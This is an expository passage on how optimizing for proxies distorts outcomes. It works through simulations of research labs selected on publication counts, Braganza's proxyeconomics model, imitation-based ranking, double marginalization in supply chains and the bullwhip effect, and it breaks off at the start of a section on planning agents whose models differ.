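Each laboratory in the model has three traits that it keeps for life. Its effort *e*, from 1 to 100, is the care it takes over data and analysis. Its power *W* is the probability that it detects a true effect. Its replication rate is the share of its studies that repeat published work.

At each time step, a laboratory starts a study with probability

1 − 0.2 × log<sub>10</sub> *e*

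so careful laboratories do fewer studies. One in ten new hypotheses is true. A true hypothesis gives a positive result with probability *W*, and a false one with probability

*α* = *W* / (1 + (1 − *W*)*e*)

The false-positive rate *α* rises with power and falls with effort. It rises with power because a laboratory could detect every true effect by declaring every hypothesis true, but it would then accept every false one too. All laboratories start with a power of 0.8 and an effort of 75, which gives an *α* of 0.05. Journals publish every positive result on a new hypothesis and no negative ones, and each publication gives the laboratory a payoff of 1.

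After each step, the program draws ten laboratories at random and removes the oldest. It then draws another ten and copies the one with the highest total payoff, much as a successful laboratory's students go on to found their own. The new laboratory inherits its parent's traits, and each trait that is free to evolve has a 1% chance of a small random change. Changes to effort are typically about one unit.

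A laboratory lives for about 100 steps. With power at 0.8 and no replication, the formulas give these expected results for one lifetime:

| Effort | False-positive rate | True findings | False findings | Share of papers that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.05 | 5.0 | 2.8 | 36% |
| 15 | 0.20 | 6.1 | 13.8 | 69% |
| 5 | 0.40 | 6.9 | 31.0 | 82% |
| 1 | 0.67 | 8.0 | 60.0 | 88% |

Careless laboratories also make more true findings, because they do more studies. If readers could easily tell which findings were false, carelessness would be an improvement. Suppose instead that each false finding cancels out a true one. A laboratory then contributes at most 2.7 net true findings, at an effort of 100, while a laboratory with an effort of 1 contributes −52. The distortion by this measure is about 55 per laboratory.

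### What evolved

Smaldino and McElreath ran each setting 50 times for a million steps. When only power could evolve, power and the false-positive rate both rose to 1. Every study then had a positive result, and 90% of the findings on new hypotheses were false. They consider this case unrealistic, since institutions can check at least some aspects of power. But when they fixed power at 0.8 and let effort evolve, effort fell and false discoveries rose.

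The advantage behind this decline is tiny at first. Cutting effort from 75 to 74 raises a laboratory's expected output by 0.6%, or about a twentieth of a paper per lifetime. No laboratory would notice the difference, and luck affects any one career far more. But the advantage adds up over many thousands of copying events. Smaldino and McElreath expect that deliberate imitation of successful laboratories would speed up the decline.

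### Replication and a coding error

"The Natural Selection of Bad Science" tests replication as a remedy and finds that effort still collapses, even under generous conditions. In the model, journals publish every replication, and each is worth half as much as a new finding. A laboratory's payoff rises by 0.1 when another laboratory confirms its result and falls by 100 when one fails to. Fixing the share of replications at 25% or even 50% of all studies slows the decline but does not stop it.

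They explain this with a simpler simulation without evolution, in which half the laboratories have an effort of 75 and half have an effort of 15. With enough replication, the careful laboratories had higher average payoffs, but the highest individual payoffs still went to careless laboratories that nobody had caught. Those lucky few matter more than the average because the evolving model copies the laboratory with the highest payoff out of ten.

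The size of the literature probably matters too. The model keeps up to a million papers available for replication, most of them by laboratories that no longer exist. If half of all studies replicate a paper drawn at random from a full literature, a given paper has at most a 0.5% chance of a replication within 100 steps. An extra false finding therefore adds 1 to a laboratory's payoff and subtracts at most 0.5 in expected penalties, even though the penalty is 100.

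Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt the model in another programming language from its published description. The programmer avoided looking at the original code until the new version was finished. The new version qualitatively reproduced four of the five original figures of simulation results, two of them with final values within 1% of the originals.

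The exception was the figure in which effort and replication evolve together. In the original, the replication rate rose from 1% to about 8%. In the new version, it rose to nearly 100% after about 730,000 steps and then fell again. Comparing the two programs revealed a programming artifact of the kind Axtell warned about. The original always used the initial replication rate of 1%, whatever rate a laboratory had inherited, so the trait had no effect on payoffs. The inherited rate drifted upwards only because random changes could not take it below zero.

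The temporary boom makes sense given the payoffs. A replication always earned 0.5, while a careful laboratory's new study earned 0.125 on average. Leaving aside the rewards and penalties for being replicated, new research has the higher payoff only when at least half of new studies have positive results, which happens at an effort of about 3.6. Effort kept falling during the boom because journals published replications of any quality and careless laboratories finished more of them, so the remedy also rewarded quantity.

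Smaldino and McElreath did not help rebuild the model, but they joined later to discuss the results and are co-authors of the replication paper. In September 2023, they published a formal correction (Smaldino and McElreath, 2023). They acknowledge the error, a reversal in the order of removal and copying, and two misprinted effort values, and state that the original conclusions are unaffected. This is reasonable because effort still collapses in the corrected model, although it takes more than a million steps to reach the originally reported values.

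### Compared with one deliberate optimizer

A laboratory that knew the formulas and wanted only to publish could compare all 100 whole-number effort levels and immediately choose level 1. Selection brings laboratories to the same level without any of them choosing it. Dividing the pressure among 100 laboratories therefore does not reduce distortion in this model. Each laboratory ends with a distortion of about 55, the same as a deliberate optimizer.

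The total selection pressure is harder to compare. Measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, choosing the best of 100 levels once amounts to 3.6 nats. Copying the best of ten laboratories amounts to 1.4 nats each time, and the population turns over about 10,000 times in a million steps, so the nominal total along one line of descent is 14,000 nats. But much of that selection acts on age and luck, which new laboratories do not inherit. Selection on effort also relies on random changes, which occur in only about one new laboratory in a hundred.

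The simulation included no deliberate optimizer, so the comparison relies only on the formulas. It also cannot show which kind of optimizer would go further, because both stop at the lowest effort the model allows. Higginson and Munafò's model of deliberate choice gives a less extreme result. According to *Simple changes of individual studies can improve the reproducibility*, they found that researchers best advance their careers by mostly seeking novel results in small studies with only 10% to 40% power.

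The clearest difference between the model and real science is speed. If a real laboratory lasts 30 years, 10,000 turnovers would take 300,000 years. Smaldino and McElreath meant their runs as illustrations, and a step in the model has no fixed length. Still, a noticeable decline within a few decades would probably require much larger differences between laboratories, or some deliberate imitation.

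Copying also removes a possible advantage of having many optimizers, which is that their methods differ. When a funder selects once among separate searchers, the losers keep their own methods. Here the winners' methods replace those of other laboratories, so the laboratories become more alike and share more of the same errors.

### Changing what gets rewarded

In *Open science and modified funding lotteries*, Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019) added research funding to the model. Each study costs one unit of money, and at every step ten laboratories apply for a single grant. Copying is still based on publications. They ran each setting 50 times for 10 million steps.

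Giving grants to the laboratories with the most publications led to runaway false discoveries. Giving grants at random slowed the rise in false discoveries, but the end result was no better. Giving grants to the applicant with the lowest false-positive rate worked well, especially when grants were small and laboratories had to keep applying.

Without such funding, publishing negative results helped little unless journals treated them exactly like positive ones. For example, if journals publish 90% of negative results, a laboratory with a false-positive rate of 0.05 publishes 91% of its studies, while one with a rate of 1 publishes almost 100% and so still has an advantage. Better peer review made the literature more reliable when reviewers caught most errors, but it did not improve the laboratories' own methods.

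A less demanding policy was a lottery that excluded only laboratories with false-positive rates above a threshold. Even a threshold of 30% cut false discoveries by 60% in many cases, compared with a pure lottery or funding by publication record. This version of the model leaves out the trade-off between rigour and speed, and Smaldino and colleagues say that restoring it would probably make the improvements smaller. The policy also requires funders to know each laboratory's false-positive rate, and if they could easily measure that, they would have much less need to count papers.

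Barnett, Zardo and Graves (2018), in *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research*, also successfully rebuilt the original model, but tested audits instead. They ran each scenario 500 times. Without audits, only 0.2% of runs avoided a collapse in quality. Auditing 1.35% of papers prevented a collapse in 71% of runs, and auditing 1.94% prevented it in 95%.

The audits worked mainly because the audited laboratories, along with their "parents" and "children", were assumed to increase their effort afterwards. Without that increase, the audits achieved almost nothing, even though they removed a third of the laboratories they examined. Small increases worked best. Every run avoided collapse when effort rose by 1 after an audit, but only 9% did when it rose by 10, because the reformed laboratories published too little to compete. Audits also failed in every run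 where effort started at 50 or less, which may be more realistic for some fields.

### Models in which good science survives

Stewart and Plotkin (2020), in *The natural selection of good science*, reach a different result by giving effort another benefit. In their model, a laboratory that puts work into theory tests hypotheses that are more likely to be true:

*P*(true) = (*b*<sub>0</sub> + *b*<sub>1</sub>(*e* − 1)) / *e*

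With *b*<sub>0</sub> = 0.01 and *b*<sub>1</sub> = 0.25, the chance rises from 1% at the lowest effort towards 25% at very high effort. In simulations with 100 laboratories, effort rose and false positives stayed rare. But when every laboratory had a 25% chance regardless of effort, bad science evolved as before, so good hypotheses help only if the chance of finding one increases with effort.

Better hypotheses alone do not prevent bad science from evolving. In the original formula, the false positive rate *α* equals 1 whenever power is 1, however hard a laboratory works. When Stewart and Plotkin used a version with this property, bad science evolved even though effort still improved hypotheses. In their main model, a diligent laboratory can keep false positives near a technical minimum even with the most powerful methods. This seems more realistic, but fields will vary in whether theory improves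 hypotheses enough to justify the effort.

Even then, good science is only one of two stable outcomes. Suppose the minimum false-positive rate is 4%, effort slows research as in the original model, and a laboratory detects every true effect. The laboratory publishes about 0.19 papers per step at an effort of 2 and 0.21 at an effort of 7, and its output slowly falls at higher efforts. At an effort of 1, however, it declares every hypothesis true and publishes one paper per step.

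A population that starts near an effort level of 7 tends to stay there, because each small reduction in effort means fewer papers. A deliberate optimizer that compared all effort levels would choose 1 and publish almost five times as much. In this model, many weak optimizers can do less damage than one strong optimizer, because selection in small steps does not reach the distant option that scores best on the metric.

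Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, also find two stable outcomes, for a different reason. In their model, reviewers adapt as well as authors. Authors choose between exploratory work and work designed to be accepted, and reviewers choose between careful and superficial assessment. If *x* is the share of authors who aim for acceptance and *y* the share of superficial reviews, the shares change at the rates

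*x*(1 − *x*)(*a* + *by*) and *ρy*(1 − *y*)(*c* + *dx*)

where *ρ* is the relative speed at which reviewers adapt. With *a* = −1, *b* = 2, *c* = −0.6 and *d* = 2, aiming for acceptance pays better once more than half of reviews are superficial. Superficial reviewing pays better once more than 30% of authors aim for acceptance. A community that starts with shares of 20% and 40% returns to exploration and careful review, but one that starts with 40% and 60% ends with neither. Temporary support for careful reviewers can therefore have a permanent effect if it moves the community across the boundary. Liu and colleagues chose their numbers for illustration, so the model does not show where any real field stands.

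The outcome also depends on what new laboratories can inherit. *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (O'Connor, 2019) applies the same cycle of removal and copying to laboratories that do either safe or risky research. Risky projects fail more often but earn more credit when they succeed. Selection can favour risky research because the few most successful risk-takers produce many of the new laboratories. If students inherit their adviser's taste for risk but not the ability to succeed at it, selection favours safe research. Fierce competition can discourage individual scientists from taking risks while selection spreads risk-taking, so individual incentives alone do not predict how a population will change.

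### Is it a threshold failure?

Manheim cites Smaldino and McElreath's simulation as an example of the catastrophic threshold, in which agents together push a total past a hidden limit. The simulation fits this description poorly because it has no such limit, and the share of false findings rises smoothly as effort falls. The damage also does not depend on a total, since a single laboratory with an effort of 1 produces 88% false findings whatever the others do. Manheim also writes that academics "find novel ways to degrade statistical rigor", but the simulated laboratories do not look for such ways. Their methods change at random, and selection determines which ones spread.

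Individual runs can still look like a threshold failure. Barnett and colleagues found that the false-positive rate usually rose slowly and then jumped. Averaging over many runs hides the jump because its timing varies. The formulas explain the jump without a threshold. Cutting effort by one unit raises output by only 0.6% at an effort of 75, but by about 12% at an effort of 5, so selection becomes much stronger as quality declines.

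Manheim's label better suits the models with two stable outcomes. In Liu and colleagues' model, no single author or reviewer can move the community across the boundary between the outcomes, but many small changes together can.

### Evidence from real careers

In the simulation, a laboratory's output rises almost ninefold as effort falls from 75 to 1. Smaldino and McElreath point to a real increase among evolutionary biologists newly hired by the French research agency CNRS, from an average of 12.5 publications in 2005 to 22 in 2013.

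Much of this growth may come from collaboration. Leibel (2026), in *More Papers, Not More Output*, studied the first ten years of about 90,000 research careers in five fields of science, engineering and health. Researchers who began publishing in 2011–2014 had 22% to 46% more papers than those who began in 1996–1999, depending on the field, but their papers had 39% to 62% more authors. When credit was divided among co-authors, the change in output ranged from a 9% fall to an 8% rise, and the rise disappeared under other reasonable assumptions.

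This weakens the case that scientists publish more by taking less care over each paper. It also suggests a way to raise the metric that the simulation leaves out. Researchers who coauthor papers can all have longer publication lists without producing more false findings. But Leibel did not measure the quality of the papers, and the five fields do not include psychology, where concern about false findings has been especially strong.

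Smaldino and McElreath's data on quality come from 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences between 1960 and 2011. The average power to detect small effects was only 0.24, and it did not improve in five decades despite repeated calls for larger studies. It did not clearly get worse either, so the data fit stagnation better than the steady decline in the simulation.

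## Competition for rank among agents who care about the goal

Most scientists want their findings to be true, a motive that the laboratory simulation leaves out. Braganza (2022), in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, extends the simulation to agents who value the goal and decide how hard to work for it. They compete for rank, so an agent's success depends on how its score compares with the others'. Braganza intends the model to cover any such contest, including hospitals competing for patients and schools competing on test scores.

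### Practices as directions

Any way of working contributes something to the proxy and something to the goal. The model represents the proxy and the goal as two directions separated by an angle *γ*, called the goal angle. At 0°, the proxy is perfect. At 90°, work that serves only the proxy does nothing for the goal, and above 90° it harms the goal.

Each agent has a practice angle *θ*, which is the direction of its work measured from the proxy. An agent with *θ* = 0 works purely for the proxy, and one with *θ* = *γ* works purely for the goal. If the agent's effort is *e*, it produces

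goal value = *e* × cos(*γ* − *θ*)

proxy value = *e* × cos *θ*

With a goal angle of 45° and an effort of 10, a fully goal-oriented agent produces a goal value of 10 and a proxy value of 7.1, and a fully proxy-oriented agent produces the reverse. An agent halfway between them, at 22.5°, produces 9.2 of each. If it turned all the way to the proxy, it would gain 0.8 in proxy value and lose 2.2 in goal value.

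### Effort and the survival threshold

The level of competition *c* is the share of agents who count as losers. The survival threshold is the proxy value that separates them from the winners, so at *c* = 0.9 an agent has to be in the top 10%. Each agent chooses its effort to maximize

*g* × goal value + reward for rank − *e*²/*t*

Here *g* is the agent's intrinsic motivation, or how much it values its own contribution to the goal. Its talent *t* averages 10, and the same effort is less of a burden to a more talented agent. A winner whose proxy value is *d* above the threshold gets a reward of *d*<sup>0.88</sup>, and a loser who is *d* below it gets −2.25 × *d*<sup>0.88</sup>. The values 0.88 and 2.25 come from prospect theory, a psychological theory in which losses weigh more than equal gains and each further unit of either matters a little less.

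Suppose the threshold is 8 and three agents have a talent of 10 but different practice angles. Their best choices are:

| Practice angle | Effort (*g* = 0) | Proxy value | Goal value | Effort (*g* = 1) | Proxy value | Goal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 8.0 | 8.0 | 5.7 | 8.4 | 8.4 | 6.0 |
| 22.5° | 8.7 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| 45° | 6.0 | 4.2 | 6.0 | 11.3 | 8.0 | 11.3 |

Without intrinsic motivation, the goal-oriented agent gives up on winning. Reaching the threshold would take an effort of 11.3, which isn't worthwhile for the agent, so it settles for 6. Braganza calls this discouragement. The discouraged agent still contributes slightly more to the goal than the fully proxy-oriented winner. In the simulation, too, some losers contributed more to the goal than many winners. With *g* = 1, the goal-oriented agent finds the extra effort worthwhile and reaches the threshold.

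In the simulation, the threshold moves because it depends on everyone's proxy values. At each step, agents take turns adjusting their effort by trying a few larger and smaller amounts. The program then removes each loser with a probability of 10%. A newcomer replaces each removed agent and copies the practice angle, but not the talent, of a randomly chosen winner, with a random change of typically 2°. The goal affects the outcome, including who survives, only through the effort agents put in.

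### Short and long contests

Most simulations had 100 agents and a goal angle of 45°, with practice angles initially spread evenly between the proxy and the goal. Braganza ran the model ten times at each level of competition, for either 100 or 10,000 steps.

In the short runs without intrinsic motivation, average proxy value and average goal value both peaked when about 60% of agents were losers. Agents had little reason to work hard when there was less competition, and many became discouraged when there was more. Talented agents survived more often, which helped the goal, but this advantage could not build up over generations the way proxy orientation did.

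The peak at 60% comes mainly from discouragement, and it moved only to about 70% when Braganza switched off the removal of losers. It also appeared with a perfect proxy, so it is not itself a Goodhart effect. The Goodhart effect appears in the gap between proxy and goal. With a goal angle of 90°, proxy value still peaked at 60%, but goal value peaked at a much lower level of competition, so anyone watching only the proxy would recommend too much competition. With goal angles well above 90°, competing on the proxy could make the contribution to the goal negative. Intrinsic motivation could then lower proxy scores while helping the goal, and would look harmful to anyone who trusted the proxy.

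With *g* = 1 and 10,000 steps, goal value peaked when only about 20% of agents were losers. This case differs from the first in both motivation and run length, but an earlier version of the model helps separate their effects. Braganza's *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* (2019) uses *g* = 1 even in its short runs. In those runs, goal value stopped improving at about 40% losers, while proxy value still peaked at about 60%. Motivation therefore seems to account for part of the shift, and the slow change in practices for the rest.

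Practices also stopped short of the proxy, settling at a similar angle whatever the level of competition. More competition only made them settle sooner. Braganza notes that this fits the data on statistical power better than the complete collapse in the laboratory simulation does.

This second result is more robust than the peaks. The peaks depend on the shape of the reward, and they disappeared when Braganza made the reward linear and also changed the selection rule. Practices still settled short of full proxy orientation in that version, and also when the reward had only two values, one for winners and one for losers.

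### Why practices stop short of the proxy

A simplified version of the model explains where practices settle. Suppose there is no threshold, and an agent instead earns a reward of *k* for every unit by which its proxy value exceeds the average. In a large population, its best effort is

*e* = (*t*/2) × (*g* cos(*γ* − *θ*) + *k* cos *θ*)

With *t* = 10, *g* = 1, *k* = 1 and a goal angle of 45°, this gives:

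| Practice angle | Effort | Proxy value | Goal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 8.5 | 8.5 | 6.0 |
| 11.25° | 9.1 | 8.9 | 7.5 |
| 22.5° | 9.2 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| 33.75° | 9.1 | 7.5 | 8.9 |
| 45° | 8.5 | 6.0 | 8.5 |

An agent at 11.25° has a higher proxy value than the fully proxy-oriented agent, which has less reason to work hard because its work contributes less to the goal. If selection favours the highest proxy value, practices settle at 11.25°. Braganza gives the same explanation for the full simulation, in which agents that drifted too close to the proxy were not motivated enough to survive.

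Braganza also ran a version in which agents choose their own practices. At each step, an agent could change its practice angle by up to 5° in either direction if that raised its utility. The population settled almost immediately at a practice angle roughly twice as large as under selection.

The simplified version gives a factor of exactly two. An agent that can choose its practice angle picks the one with the highest utility, *φ*, where

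tan *φ* = *g* sin *γ* / (*k* + *g* cos *γ*)

Selection settles at *φ*/2 for any values of *g*, *k*, *t* and *γ*. In the example, *φ* is 22.5°. Doubling the agents' motivation raises *φ* to about 30°, and doubling the reward for rank instead lowers *φ* to about 15°.

Distortion, measured as the shortfall from the highest goal value in the table (8.9), is 1.4 under selection and 0.4 when agents choose for themselves. The agents who choose are stronger optimizers, since they adjust their practices as well as their effort, yet they damage the goal less because they weigh the proxy against it, while selection responds only to the proxy. Their extra optimizing power helps only because they value the goal. Without intrinsic motivation, *φ* is zero, so both processes end in full proxy orientation, and the stronger optimizers get there sooner.

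### Lock-in

Braganza calls it lock-in when a system stays oriented towards a proxy even though its members know about the problems this causes. In the simulation, every agent values the goal and knows how little its own work contributes to it, but average practices do not improve. Braganza's real-world examples include standardized tests and the journal impact factor, a measure of how often papers cite a journal's articles. Both remain in use despite widespread dissatisfaction.

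Lock-in in the main model is partly due to the rules, because an agent keeps its practice angle for life and what it knows about the goal can change only how hard it works. But the compromise persists in the simplified version, where agents can choose their angle. An agent at 22.5° that turned towards the goal on its own would lose more in rank than it gained in satisfaction.

The agents could all gain by agreeing to ignore the ranking. The reward for rank depends on the difference from the average, so rewards and penalties always add up to zero across the group. If everyone worked purely for the goal and put in only as much effort as they found worthwhile, each agent's effort would fall from 9.2 to 5 and its utility would rise from 0 to 2.5. However, each agent's goal value would also fall, from 8.5 to 5, which would hurt anyone who depends on their work. Competition pulls the agents' work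 towards the proxy, but it also makes them work so much harder that the goal benefits overall.

### Ten agents or five hundred

Braganza varied the number of agents from 10 to 500. Larger populations gave more consistent results from run to run, but the number of agents had little effect on where practices settled, which depended mostly on the goal angle and the strength of intrinsic motivation.

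This is evidence that adding optimizers need not add distortion, but the result depends on how the model defines competition. In the model, a fixed share of the population loses, so an agent among 500 faces the same odds as an agent among 10. In many real contests, the number of places is fixed instead. If the number of researchers competing for 40 posts rises from 100 to 400, the share who lose rises from 60% to 90%. Judging by the simulation, practices would still settle at about the same angle, but sooner, and more researchers would become discouraged.

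The simulation also has no single optimizer to compare with the group. The simplified version allows a rough comparison, because a single owner who maximized the agents' total utility would impose the agreement described above, and each agent would produce a goal value of 5 instead of 8.5. But an owner who cared only about the goal would demand as much effort as possible. Whether one optimizer does better than many therefore depends on whether effort counts against the result.

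The model has only one proxy. Braganza points out that competitions can also interlock, as when authors compete for space in journals that themselves compete for attention, but does not simulate this.

The most generous assumption is probably that agents know the goal. The 2019 version defines the goal as only the aspects that individual agents know about. Intrinsic motivation cannot protect against harm that nobody notices, such as the harm from crossing the hidden limit in Manheim's threshold model. Agents who misjudged their contribution could also put their effort into the wrong things. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (2023) examines whether proxies fail in economics, machine learning and ecology for the same underlying reason.

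### Copying whoever is on top

Practices can also spread without anyone losing their place, because people copy those who rank above them. *Don't follow the leader* (Livan, 2019) simulates 200 agents who repeatedly choose among 1,000 actions, much as researchers choose among fields. Each action has a potential, and each agent has an ability at each action, all random numbers between 0 and 1. An agent's payoff is the potential of the chosen action times the agent's ability at that action.

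At every step, the program ranks the agents by their total payoff so far. An agent then repeats its last action with a probability equal to the payoff it just received, so it usually keeps an action that pays 0.9 and usually drops one that pays 0.1. An agent that switches has two ways to find a new action:

- with probability *q*, it copies the last action of a randomly chosen agent ranked above it;
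- otherwise, it picks an action at random.

Livan ran each setting 500 times for 500 steps. Total payoff rose with *q* until about *q* = 0.9, then fell slightly. Inequality rose over the whole range of *q*. The top tenth of agents gained steadily from more imitation, but at high values of *q* the bottom tenth earned less than they would have by choosing at random.

Imitation can raise the total payoff while harming the agents at the bottom. A random action has an average payoff of 0.25, but an agent that only picks at random averages about 0.39 per step in the long run, because it stays longer with actions that suit it. If everyone instead copies the same action, with a potential of 0.9, the average payoff rises to 0.45, since the average ability is 0.5. But an agent with an ability of 0.05 at that action gets only 0.045, and whenever it switches, copying leads it back to the same action.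 A typical agent has some action among the 1,000 that would give it about 0.96, but it is unlikely to find that action by copying.

The ranking also became a worse guide to ability, which Livan measured as an agent's average payoff across all actions and as its payoff from its best action. The link between rank and average payoff weakened steadily as *q* rose, while the link between rank and best payoff was strongest at a *q* of about 0.3 and weakened after that. Agents also used fewer different actions as imitation increased. At *q* = 0.9, the ranking barely changed after an early period, so a few agents who had been lucky at the start stayed on top, whereas at *q* = 0.1 agents in the middle and at the bottom could still rise. These patterns held for other numbers of agents and actions.

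A fair amount of imitation therefore helps maximize the total payoff, but it makes the ranking less useful for identifying the most able agents.

Imitation differs from selection in what gets passed on. In Braganza's selection model, a copied practice has the same effect for every agent, apart from differences in effort. In Livan's imitation model, an agent copies an action but not the ability that made it successful, much as students in O'Connor's model inherit a taste for risk but not the skill to succeed at it. Imitation is also faster, since an agent can change its action at every step without first being replaced. Because Livan's ranking counts all past payoffs, early luck keeps influencing what others copy, whereas Braganza's agents win or lose on their current scores.

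Livan's agents have no memory, so they cannot return to an action that suited them. The reward for an action also doesn't depend on how many agents choose it, so the model excludes crowding, as in a fishery, and any benefit from joining a popular field.

De Domenico, Caccioli and colleagues (2024), in *Imitation versus serendipity in ranking dynamics*, add such a bonus and separate what an action pays the agent from what it is worth to society. An agent's payoff is its ability times the share of agents who choose the same action. Agents who switch either pick at random or choose actions in proportion to their popularity. The outcome changes abruptly with the share of random picks. In a simplified version with two actions, where every agent has the same ability *α* at both, one action becomes dominant if the share of random picks is below

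*α*/(2 − *α*)

For an ability of 0.5, that is one third.

In the full simulation, with 250 agents and 100 actions, imitation without any random picks brought everyone to the same action. In about 20% of runs, that action had a below-average value to society. This is only slightly better than the agents' first choices, about 25% of which are below average, because agents choose their first action with a probability proportional to its social value. Average social benefit was still higher under imitation than under mostly random choice, but it varied far more between runs because all 250 agents ended up with the same action, good or bad.

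## How distortions pass through chains and networks

In the models of selection and imitation, any agent could affect any other. In a supply chain or a large organization, an agent usually deals with only a few neighbours, and its effect on everybody else depends on how those neighbours react.

### Successive markups

In the earlier market example, buyers want 1 − *p* units of a product at price *p*, production costs nothing, and a single seller charges 0.5 and supplies half a unit.

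Now suppose a manufacturer sells through a shop. The manufacturer charges the shop *w* per unit, and the shop then sets the price for buyers. The shop earns

(*p* − *w*)(1 − *p*)

The shop earns the most at *p* = (1 + *w*)/2, so it orders (1 − *w*)/2 units. The manufacturer can work this out in advance, so it expects to earn *w*(1 − *w*)/2, which is highest at *w* = 0.5. The shop then charges 0.75, and buyers get only a quarter of a unit. Each further seller in the chain halves the supply again. Distortion is again the amount by which total surplus falls short of its maximum, 0.5.

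| Sellers in a row | Price | Supply | Sellers' total profit | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.188 | 0.281 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.109 | 0.383 |

Three weak optimizers leave both buyers and themselves worse off than one strong optimizer would, because a seller that raises its price considers its own lost sales but not the sales that the other sellers lose. A teaching note from MIT OpenCourseWare concludes that such firms jointly exert "too much market power for their own good".

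*Doubling Back on Double Marginalization* (Linnemer, 2022) traces the idea to the French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot, who in 1838 described separate monopolists selling the copper and zinc needed for brass. A year later, the engineer Charles Ellet calculated that dividing a transport line between two companies would raise the total toll by a third. Both concluded that a merger would benefit the firms as well as their customers.

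Cournot's sellers set their prices at the same time, which does less damage. By Linnemer's formulas, *n* sellers then supply 1/(*n* + 1) units, compared with 1/2<sup>*n*</sup> when they set prices one after another. For ten sellers, that is 0.09 compared with 0.001. The order matters because a manufacturer that moves first knows the shop will absorb half of any price increase by cutting its own markup, so the manufacturer loses fewer sales when it raises its price. Setting prices at the same time can do more damage if demand is very convex, meaning it falls steeply at low prices and then levels off.

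When sellers set prices at the same time, each seller's payoff is its markup times 1 − *P*, where *P* is the total price. A fisher in the shared-resource game has the same payoff, with boats in place of markups. As in that game, dividing control among more sellers pushes the total from 0.5 towards 1. But the best total here is 0.5 for the sellers and zero for society, so adding sellers makes the outcome worse by either standard.

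The result also depends on the contracts in these models, which let sellers charge only a price per unit. Linnemer cites a 2019 finding by Patrick Rey and Jean Tirole that voluntary price caps are enough to solve Cournot's version of the problem.

### Sellers in a network

Hinnosaar (2023), in *Price Setting on a Network*, extends the model from chains to networks. A link from one firm to another means that the first commits to its price and the second responds to it. With the same demand and no costs, the final price is

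*P* = *B*/(1 + *B*)

where *B* is the number of sellers, plus the number of links, plus the number of longer paths. Two sellers in a row have one link, so *B* is 3 and the price is 0.75, as before. Three sellers in a row have three links, because the first seller's price affects both of the others, and one path of two steps. *B* is then 7 and the price is 0.875.

One of Hinnosaar's examples has six firms: a labour supplier, a transport company, a communications company, a producer, a distributor and a retailer. They have six links and one two-step path, so *B* is 13 and the price is 0.93. The price would be 0.86 if the same firms had no links and 0.98 if they were all in a row. Across these arrangements, the distortion ranges from 0.37 to 0.48, compared with 0.125 for a single owner. The damage therefore depends on how the optimizers are linked as well as how many there are, although in this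 example any arrangement of six is much worse than a single owner.

The effect of the links depends on the shape of demand. With linear demand, the labour supplier and the retailer each charge four times as much as the producer. With logit demand, which is common in empirical work and never quite reaches zero, all six firms charge almost the same, between 1.002 and 1.010. Hinnosaar shows that under logit demand, the links soon make almost no difference as the number of sellers grows.

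### Orders that amplify errors

The firms in these price models are fully informed and make no mistakes, but supply chains can also magnify errors. Managers call this the bullwhip effect. Chen, Drezner and colleagues recount in *The Bullwhip Effect* that Procter & Gamble executives coined the term after noticing that parents bought nappies at a fairly constant rate while shops' orders varied. Wholesalers' orders to the company varied even more.

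*Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain* (2000) calculates how much forecasting and delivery times contribute. Suppose a shop keeps a target stock equal to *L* times its average demand over the last *p* periods. *L* stands for the delivery time, and *L* = 1 means that an order placed at the end of one period arrives at the start of the next. Each period, the shop orders what it has just sold plus any change in the target:

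order = (1 + *L*/*p*) × latest demand − (*L*/*p*) × demand *p* periods earlier

With *L* = 1 and *p* = 5, the two multipliers are 1.2 and 0.2. If demand is normally 100 but reaches 110 once, the shop's orders depart from 100 twice. It first orders 112, then orders 98 five periods later, when the 110 drops out of the average.

If demand varies independently from period to period, the variance of orders equals the variance of demand multiplied by

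1 + 2*L*/*p* + 2*L*²/*p*²

This is 1.48 in the example. The wholesaler sees only the shop's orders and applies the same rule to them, and so do the next two stages. The increases multiply, so after four stages the variance has grown at least 1.48<sup>4</sup> = 4.8 times. If all four stages see final demand and use the same forecast, their delivery times add up instead, which gives

1 + 2(4)/5 + 2(4²)/5² = 3.88

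Simchi-Levi's *Analysis of Inventory Models with Limited Demand Information* gives the same pair of formulas. The figure of 4.8 is only a lower bound. If we follow the ordering rule exactly through all four stages, the variance grows by a factor of about 6.3, because each stage also reacts to the swings created by the previous one. Sharing the demand data therefore removes much of the amplification, but far from all of it.

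A single firm with a delivery time of four periods would also produce the 3.88, so four stages that share their data do as badly as one firm with their combined delay. Four stages that don't share their data do worse. Chen and colleagues show that the bound on the total orders of many shops side by side is the same as for one shop, so in this model the number of optimizers matters only when they are in a row.

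The model assumes that firms can return unwanted stock for free, although simulations suggest this makes little difference. The assumption that demand is independent from one period to the next matters more. When demand has a constant average and no pattern, recent sales barely help predict future demand, and a shop that kept a fixed stock target would pass demand on unchanged. Averaging demand over 50 periods instead of five would reduce the growth in order variance per stage from 48% to 4%, but the firm would be slow to notice a real change in demand.

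This is amplified error, not gaming, because no firm in the model gains by ordering more than it needs. Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997) list both forecasting and a "rationing game" among four sources of the bullwhip effect. In that game, shops that expect a shortage exaggerate their orders because the supplier divides its stock according to order size.

Suppose a supplier has 80 units, which it divides in proportion to orders, and two shops need 50 each. If both order 50, each gets 40. If one orders 75, it gets 48 and the other gets 32. If both order 75, each gets 40 again, but the supplier now sees orders for 150 units when the shops need only 100. This is a Goodhart failure, because order size was a reasonable proxy for need until the supplier used it to allocate stock. If the supplier then buys materials based on those orders, the distortion moves further up the chain.

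### Agents with different models of the network

In the forecasting example, each firm reacts to what it observes. Some agents instead have to plan in advance, using a model of what everybody else will do. Ferguson, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Game-to-Real Gap*, study what happens when their models differ slightly. Agent *i* chooses an action *u*<sub>i</sub> and has the cost

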